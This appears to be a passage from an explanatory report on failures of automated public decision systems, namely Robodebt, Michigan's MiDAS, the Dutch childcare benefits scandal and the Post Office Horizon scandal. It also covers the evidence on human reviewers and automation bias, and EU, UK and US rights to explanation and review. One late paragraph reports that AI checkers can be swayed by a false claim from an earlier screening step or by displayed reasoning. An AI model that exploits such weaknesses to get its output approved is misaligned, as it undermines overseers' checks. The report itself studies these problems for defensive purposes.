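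The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the inquiry. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

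People who challenged their debts often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn benefit decisions, was not satisfied in 431 cases that a debt based on averaging was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114. In 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, explained in detail why the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal or change its practice.

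The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager of the department's appeals branch had never read Carney's key decision. She told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, or fewer than one a week. Reading them all might still have been a poor use of time, but the department could have assigned a few people to look for points on which it kept losing.

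The scheme ended only after the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Claimants filed a class action that November. The government later cancelled the debts and refunded the money, and in 2021 it agreed to pay about A$112 million more. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which led to a second settlement.

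In June 2026 the Federal Court approved that settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People whose money the government wrongly collected can take a fixed A$1,750. Most of those who paid nothing, or who in fact owed at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they prove a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment. Some people bereaved by a death that a Robodebt contributed to can also claim. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

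### Michigan's fraud software

Robodebt treated a discrepancy in the data as a debt, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency treated one as fraud. The agency's software, MiDAS, ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. MiDAS also reopened cases from as early as 2007.

Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The agency would record wages of $500 for every week, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed to be unemployed. At the time, state law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she had received $3,000 in benefits, she could have to repay that amount plus a $12,000 penalty, for a total of $15,000 before interest.

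MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency admitted that the software had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. The agency dropped averaged-wage cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not, so not all of these reversals prove innocence.

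The error rate was therefore about half as high where staff were involved. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so only an experiment could show how much of the difference was due to the staff. Even when staff were involved, nearly half of the accusations were found to be wrong on review.

Michigan had several other checks on paper.

| Check | Why it failed or came late |
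|---|---|
| Federal supervision | The US Department of Labor banned the averaging of wages only after the state had used it |
| Notice and objection | Notices were so poor that people could not appeal in time |
| Appeals | Only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, but a win helped only the person who had appealed |
| State auditor | Reported in February and April 2016, after the agency had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically |
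| Politicians | A member of Congress called for a review of all the cases in December 2016 |
| Press | Local television exposed wrongful accusations from about 2015, well over a year after the launch |

The appeal results and the finding about notices come from the auditor's work, as summarised in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes the station's year of reports on people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Even though people with good cases are more likely to appeal, an agency that loses 92% of appeals has strong evidence that something is wrong, and people can see this without understanding the software.

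The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017. In 2022 the state also agreed to a $20 million class action settlement. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

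In the Netherlands, the law and the way it was interpreted did more damage than any calculation. The state paid most of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times (2020). For example, if a parent received €10,000 and paid only €1,500 of a required €2,000 contribution, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000, which is 20 times the shortfall.

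Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from parents caught up in the affair. No reliable error rate exists because nobody has reassessed all the files.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that helped choose whom officials investigated. It learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score, with nationality as one factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a score was high, so they lacked the information they needed to question the selection.

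Parents had little chance to object, because the authority stopped their payments without giving reasons. Judges generally accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation. Before then, an appeal could uphold an unjust decision and make the next parent's case harder.

People inside and outside the tax authority recognised the problem earlier. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 affected families and also called for compensation, which it could recommend but not order. From 2018, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws helped turn these cases into a national scandal.

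The Dutch parliament had demanded tough action against fraud and passed the strict laws. A parliamentary committee later concluded in *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a role, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021.

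A second inquiry into how this happened found that agencies had moved from helping people to preventing fraud, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Digitisation and budget cuts also left people with less help to complete forms, just as mistakes on those forms began to have worse consequences.

The government now pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, but it has struggled to establish who the victims are. Around 20,000 parents may have received compensation wrongly, according to NL Times (2026), which cites a newspaper investigation. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure. At €30,000 each, those payments would total €600 million. The ministry had assumed that its records of letters were incomplete, so it decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. This was a reasonable way to avoid repeating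 the original injustice, but complete records would have made the choice unnecessary.

### Why tribunals and ombudsmen acted late

A tribunal usually sees only the people who complain, and it decides their cases one at a time. There are 545 known rulings on averaging, about one for every 800 people with a Robodebt. A department that loses every such case can still collect from the other 799 in every 800, so it has little financial reason to change its method.

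By not appealing against Carney's decisions, the department avoided the risk of an adverse ruling from a higher court, which would have been much harder to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings, which would let other claimants use them. It also recommended that Services Australia alert senior officials to rulings that raised significant legal questions. These changes would have helped Ben if someone else had already won on the same point.

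An ombudsman can examine a whole system but depends on the agency for documents and usually cannot force it to change. The royal commission therefore recommended a law requiring departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations. Such a law makes it riskier for officials to give misleading answers, though an investigator would still need enough technical and legal staff to recognise them.

A Dutch court showed that judges can stop an automated system without waiting for thousands of people to complain. The system, SyRI, which ministry officials devised in 2014, combined government data to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to Dutch News' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the legislation itself, so they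 did not have to find someone whom the system had wrongly accused.

The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent enough for people to check how it used their data. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, so it did not ban risk scoring. Although the ruling came late for a safeguard, more than five years after the legislation, it was early enough to prevent wider use.

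Courts can also make an error much worse if they trust a computer too readily. The UK Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. BCS's *Post Office Horizon scandal report volume one* (2025) reports that prosecutors wrongfully charged more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, many with theft or false accounting, after Horizon showed missing money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that bugs had made Horizon show gains and losses that weren't real, and that some employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

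English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters therefore had to raise doubts about Horizon, a system whose technical records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Lee Castleton blamed the computer for a £35,000 shortfall and refused to pay. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* recounts that the Post Office spent more than £300,000 on taking him to court and bankrupted him. In another case, an expert found problems with Horizon. The Post Office paid the sub-postmaster and made her sign a confidentiality agreement, so other sub-postmasters could not use the finding.

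Computer Weekly reported problems with the Post Office's Horizon system in 2009, but prosecutions continued for years. The Post Office later said that more than £1.2 billion in compensation had gone to 9,100 people (*We apologise unreservedly*). In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Replacing it would require prosecutors to show that a system was reliable. This would take time in every case with computer evidence, but prosecutors usually have much better access to the supplier than defendants do.

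### What the software added

Changing the software alone would have helped in some of these cases but not others. Robodebt could have used the same average only to select files for an official to check. Ben's file would have been selected, and one payslip would have resolved the question. The harm came because officials chose to treat the average as proof and make the claimant disprove it. Automation let them do this to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone first finding out what each person had earned.

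In the Dutch case, a fairer risk model would have reduced discrimination in the choice of families to investigate. But families chosen at random would still have lost their whole allowance over a small mistake. Horizon is different because faulty software created the false shortfalls. People then concealed its faults, threatened sub-postmasters and brought prosecutions.

None of these systems used a language model. Robodebt and MiDAS relied on simple division, so a lawyer or claimant could explain the error in a sentence. An AI system that weighs many documents may make different errors in different cases, which would be harder to find. The Dutch risk model comes closest to this problem because, by Amnesty's account, officials could not see why it had selected someone.

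A modern AI agent might have avoided Robodebt's particular mistake. With access to Ben's payslips, it could have noticed that his earnings stopped in December. It could also have warned officials that averaging conflicted with the law. But better analysis does little if the people in charge can hide or ignore it. Lawyers had already warned of the legal conflict in 2014, and officials went ahead anyway.

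These cases are strong evidence that a government can keep a faulty system running long after its own lawyers or tribunals have identified the fault. They cannot show how often automation fails, because they are famous for having failed. A random sample would also include many systems that work well and many small errors that nobody has investigated. The cases also do not show that officials would have done better by hand, as the Dutch experience makes clear.

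Australia's royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, public access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with power to audit them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026 an Australian MP was still calling for such a framework and said advances in AI made it increasingly urgent (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

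## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes but miss others, as in Michigan's fraud cases, and they also overturn some correct decisions. How much they help depends mainly on how often the machine is wrong and whether they have evidence to check its decisions against.

### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge pointed out that people end up checking software chosen because it outperforms them, and warned that they lose skills they no longer practise. Assessing 40 claims a day keeps a caseworker in practice, but one who only approves that many assessments may struggle when the software passes on an unusual claim to assess in full.

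Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If the software is wrong in 5% of claims, someone who checks 40 a day sees about two errors a day. If it is wrong in 0.1%, they see about one every five weeks. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI answers, concludes that it is difficult to help reviewers who know the AI is usually right.

Reviewers often have very little time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend four minutes on each debt case in which the defendant has not responded. They must check more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement. People are most likely to skip independent checks when under mental strain, according to a review by Parasuraman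 and Manzey summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Disagreeing with the machine can also be risky. A caseworker who overrides a correct refusal is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who approves a wrong refusal can blame the software. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Agreeing with the software takes one click, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reports that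 some US agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override.

### What experiments have found

Linda Skitka and colleagues ran an experiment on automation bias in 1999, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The others watched the instruments themselves and monitored them better.

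People using the computer made errors of omission, missing events that it did not flag. A caseworker would make the same kind of error by overlooking a duplicate payment because the software raised no alert. People using the computer also made errors of commission, following its advice even when the instruments contradicted it. A caseworker who approves Ana's refusal while her payslips are on the screen makes this kind of error.

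Risk scores pose a different problem, because nobody can look up whether a prediction will come true. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people recruited online to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant judged 40 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. One group saw only a description of the defendant, and five groups also saw an algorithm's prediction in different ways. Each estimate earned a score:

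score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again, and 0 otherwise. For a defendant who did neither, an estimate of 30% scores 0.91 and an estimate of 70% scores 0.51.

The participants scored an average of 0.768, and the algorithm scored 0.803. About 32% of the defendants missed court or were arrested again, so a person who answered "30%" every time would have beaten the participants' average, with about 0.78. Seeing the algorithm's prediction helped in four of the five groups. But participants could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. They also responded to its advice differently depending on the defendant's race. In a parallel experiment with loan applications, the 732 participants could not judge accuracy either. All the participants in both experiments were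 laypeople, so judges and loan officers might do better.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But with both kinds of advice, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern of following advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

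When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The childcare benefits scandal had recently made discrimination by algorithm national news, which may have made officials more cautious. A biased reviewer is still a serious problem for oversight, because the reviewer could correct the machine's errors about one group and leave the same errors about another.

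Outside the laboratory, people sometimes trust the machine too much and sometimes override it wrongly. Green cites a study in which London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overrode risk scores, often to detain people recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some overrides may have been right, since judges can know things the score leaves out, but that explains the racial gap less convincingly.

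Newer evidence on language models is more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks a file against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, on average across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students got right.

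The students were new to the work and had more than twice as long per case as court staff, so serving attorneys may use the assistant differently. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, which would help the court but give reviewers less practice at spotting them.

### How review can add errors

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these but wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19 errors. At ten minutes per decision, the review takes about 167 hours and reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 49.

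Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors caught ÷ share of correct decisions wrongly overturned > correct decisions ÷ wrong decisions

In this example the left side is 40% ÷ 2%, or 20, and the right side is 950 ÷ 50, or 19. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Errors by the machine | Corrected | Added | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
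| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Reviewer is quicker to reject: catches 52%, wrongly overturns 4% | 50 | 26 | 38 | 62 |
| Machine makes only 10 errors | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| Reviewer sees only 100 flagged decisions, which include 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 1 | 39 |

A reviewer who rejects more decisions does not necessarily review better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies a distinction from research on human monitors. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is the amount of doubt it takes to reject an answer. In the fourth row, the reviewer has the same sensitivity as before but a lower criterion, and catches six more errors but adds 19 more.

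Review also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If the machine makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer would have to catch errors at 99 times the rate of wrongly overturning correct decisions just to break even. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI outperformed people and gained where it did not. Adding a person to a better system can therefore make the result worse, even if the two together do better than the person alone.

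Sending the reviewer only flagged decisions is the most efficient change in the table. It removes about 11 errors with a tenth of the work, but only if the flag picks out errors, and many filters would miss one like Ana's.

Error counts can be misleading, however, because some errors do much more harm than others. In 204 reviews by unaided students in the Los Angeles experiment, 11 files had a defect that ruled out a judgment. The students missed about three of these and wrongly rejected about 35 valid files, for a total of about 38 errors. With the assistant, the total fell to about 20. Someone who approved every file would have made only 11 errors, but each would have been a wrongful judgment against a person, possibly followed by deductions from their wages. A wrongly rejected file mostly means extra time and paperwork for a company that buys debts. If the court considers a wrongful judgment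 ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, approving everything is as bad as 110 wrongful rejections, compared with about 38 for the assisted students.

An agency therefore has to decide how to weigh the errors before it can say whether review is worthwhile. In the original example, the 20 corrections might all reverse wrongful refusals, and the 19 new errors might all be undeserved payments. The number of errors would barely change, but 20 families would receive money they are owed.

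### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make flawed algorithms safe. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, a term with no settled legal definition.

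Green sees two flaws in these policies. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, and then answer critics by saying that staff check every result.

Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had previously acknowledged the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

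Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges use a reoffending score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the concerns about accuracy and fairness that led the court to insist on discretion.

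Green would instead require an agency to prove in advance that a system and its oversight work. The agency would first decide whether the use is acceptable. If it is, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well independent, open tests support using the algorithm for that task.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
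|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Wherever people and software would work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the software. It would then publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

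Such tests are practical even in court. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), researchers gave a judge risk scores in randomly selected cases to compare the judge's release decisions with and without the scores.

Public approval might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to disclose income averaging, which its Cabinet proposal left out. But officials willing to mislead a Cabinet may also write a misleading test report, and a council may lack the expertise to question it. Green's process would therefore work better if someone outside the agency ran the tests.

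### In defence of case review

The best field evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff overrode many of the wrong scores the tool showed them. Staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not take into account, so they had an independent reason to doubt a score.

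Much of Green's evidence comes from tasks without such a check. Participants who predicted whether a defendant would return to court had almost the same facts as the algorithm and used them less well. In Ana's case, the reviewer can look at her payslips, which show when she earned the money. The reviewer can notice that €6,000 is labelled as back pay without being better than the software at calculating income. Review should therefore work best where the reviewer can settle the question by reading a document and has time to do so.

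Defenders of case review also value it for reasons other than accuracy. People may want someone who can listen to them and take responsibility for the decision. Case review can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Green accepts some of this and does not propose simply removing people. The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green wants evidence that reviewers improve decisions before an agency may rely on them, whereas many laws are based on the assumption that they do.

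Green would still object to some automated systems even if human reviewers caught every mistake. Correcting every wrong match from a facial recognition system, for example, could make it more acceptable for the police to track people in public. Checking individual matches cannot settle whether the police should do that at all, which is a political question.

### Which remedies help?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best experimental support. In Green and Chen's study, people who made their own prediction first and could then revise it were the most accurate group in both experiments, but they still could not tell how reliable the algorithm was. The method saves the agency little time, because the reviewer does a full assessment of every case. It makes most sense for decisions that can do serious harm, such as refusing a benefit.

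Evidence that reviewers can check seems more useful to them than explanations. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso 2026) describes experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources that readers could check helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The Los Angeles assistant quotes the court file for this reason, and it saved students the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages. In Ana's case, a link to the payslip would give her caseworker evidence to check, while "income above the limit" is only an explanation.

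Green reports that automation bias persists even after reviewers are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that awareness is too narrow a goal because system design and workplace conditions also cause the bias. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

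*Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which automation bias fell when people had less mental work and when they felt accountable for their decisions. Smaller caseloads address the first of these conditions. In Los Angeles, the court had rejected none of the six seriously defective requests in a random sample of more than 90, while unaided students rejected 73% of the seriously defective files they saw. The students had ten minutes instead of four, but they also had a checklist, so the extra time may not be the only reason for the difference. Neither finding establishes how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day.

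Statistics on how often reviewers override a machine are easy to collect but can be misread. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers classified images with an AI's help. When others could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often but did not become better at spotting its mistakes. The result was about the same as overriding 14% of the accepted recommendations at random. Setting a minimum override rate could have the same effect. Override statistics are more useful for comparing groups. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' departures from identical risk scores followed a racial pattern. The pattern appeared only when researchers analysed many cases together.

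An audit can show whether the overrides were right. In the original example, the reviewer overturns 39 decisions. An experienced colleague could re-examine them all in less than a day, at ten minutes each, and would find that 19 of the overrides were mistakes. Finding the 30 missed errors is harder because they are scattered among 961 approved decisions, and a random sample of 100 would contain about three. The auditor should decide each case without seeing the earlier answers, or the audit will repeat the same bias.

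Planted test errors, which the EDPS recommends, measure the catch rate more quickly because the agency knows where they are. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, the estimate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If the reviewer catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. The agency should also include difficult but correct decisions, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The test covers only the kinds of error planted, so a reviewer who does well on misspelt names may still miss errors involving back pay. Staff also have to remove the planted files before they affect a real claimant.

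A second AI system can check every decision without tiring, but it can be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI checker's verdict, even when the checker could inspect the evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* found that showing an AI overseer the steps behind an answer can change how readily it approves the answer, even if the answer is no better. An agency can reduce both problems by giving the checker the original documents without the first system's conclusion or reasoning.

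The second AI would be most useful as the flag in the table, choosing which 100 decisions a person reads. Where possible, it should also use different data from the first. If both systems are given only Ana's yearly total of €16,800, both will probably put her over the limit, and a reviewer who sees matching results will be less likely to look for the payslips.

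## What rights to an explanation, human review and appeal does the law give?

People in the EU can usually ask a person to review an important decision that software made alone, and can ask how the software reached it. UK law gives people similar rights once a decision has been made, but lets organisations automate more freely. In the US, public agencies must follow a fair procedure, while private lenders mainly have to give reasons for their decisions. Australia has reformed its tribunals and privacy law since Robodebt but has been slower to adopt general rules on automated decisions. Most of these rights help people only if they suspect a mistake and act on it.

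### When is a decision "based solely" on software?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any software that uses personal data, whether or not the software uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

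Despite the ban, an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then obtain human review, give their view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must itself provide at least these safeguards.

Ana's housing benefit agency therefore needs such a law if its software refuses claims without anyone opening the file. If a caseworker approves each refusal, Article 22 may not apply. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the caseworker's approval takes the decision outside Article 22 only if the check is more than a token one and the caseworker has the authority and competence to change the result. A caseworker who sees only "€1,400, limit €1,200" and clicks "approve" would probably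 fail that test. But Ana cannot tell from her letter what the caseworker saw or how long the check took, so she may not know that she has these rights.

### A credit score can be a decision

In the 2023 case, a bank refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after the German company SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

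The CJEU disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA had calculated this one automatically. The score also had to affect OQ significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

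Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain OQ's score, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court did not set a percentage of refusals at which a bank draws "strongly" on a low score. Suppose two banks each receive low scores for 100 applicants. The first refuses 97 of them, while the second also looks at income and savings and refuses 60. The score probably counts as a decision at the first bank but not at the second, and the answer is unclear for a bank that refuses 80. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding, so another scoring company could argue that its customers rely less on its scores.

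The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. It does not directly settle cases where a single agency calculates the score and has a caseworker act on it, but it is hard to see why Ana should have weaker rights because one agency does both.

### What an explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found in a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". She tried to enforce that ruling before another court, which asked the EU court what such information should include.

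According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not use it.

Under this standard, "income above the limit" would be a poor explanation for Ana, and so would 4,000 lines of code. A good explanation could be short: "We took €16,800 from your tax record, divided it by 12 and compared the result with the limit of €1,200 a month. With a yearly total of €14,400 or less, you would have qualified." Ana could see at once that the agency had included her back pay and that her total would be €10,800 without it.

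Explaining a scoring model with 200 inputs is harder. Many changes could have produced a different result, and the company chooses which to mention. It could truthfully tell an applicant that a longer credit history would have helped, without mentioning that a stranger's debt had lowered the score much more.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes such information from the right of access.

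An explanation is also less useful if it arrives late. The GDPR allows an organisation one month to answer a request for information, and up to two more if the request is complex. In Germany, people generally have one month to object to a benefit decision. Someone who waits for the explanation could miss the deadline, so it is safer to object at once and add the reasons later.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider reform described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft that EU governments discussed in early 2026 appeared to drop the change.

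### Which AI Act duties apply now?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

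| Provision | What it requires | When it applies to benefits and credit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Organisations that use the system must assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support, and tell people that the system helps decide about them | From 2 December 2027 |
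| Article 50 | Covers transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Organisations that use the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision to people who ask | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. They could require an agency to tell Ana that its online assistant is a chatbot. The duty to tell her that an AI system helped refuse her claim is in Article 26, so it starts in December 2027.

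The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply, and the July law did not postpone it. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply in December 2027. An organisation could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start have even longer to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for developers and users of such systems if they are intended for public authorities. A private lender's older system has no such deadline, and the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design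 could therefore avoid these duties for years.

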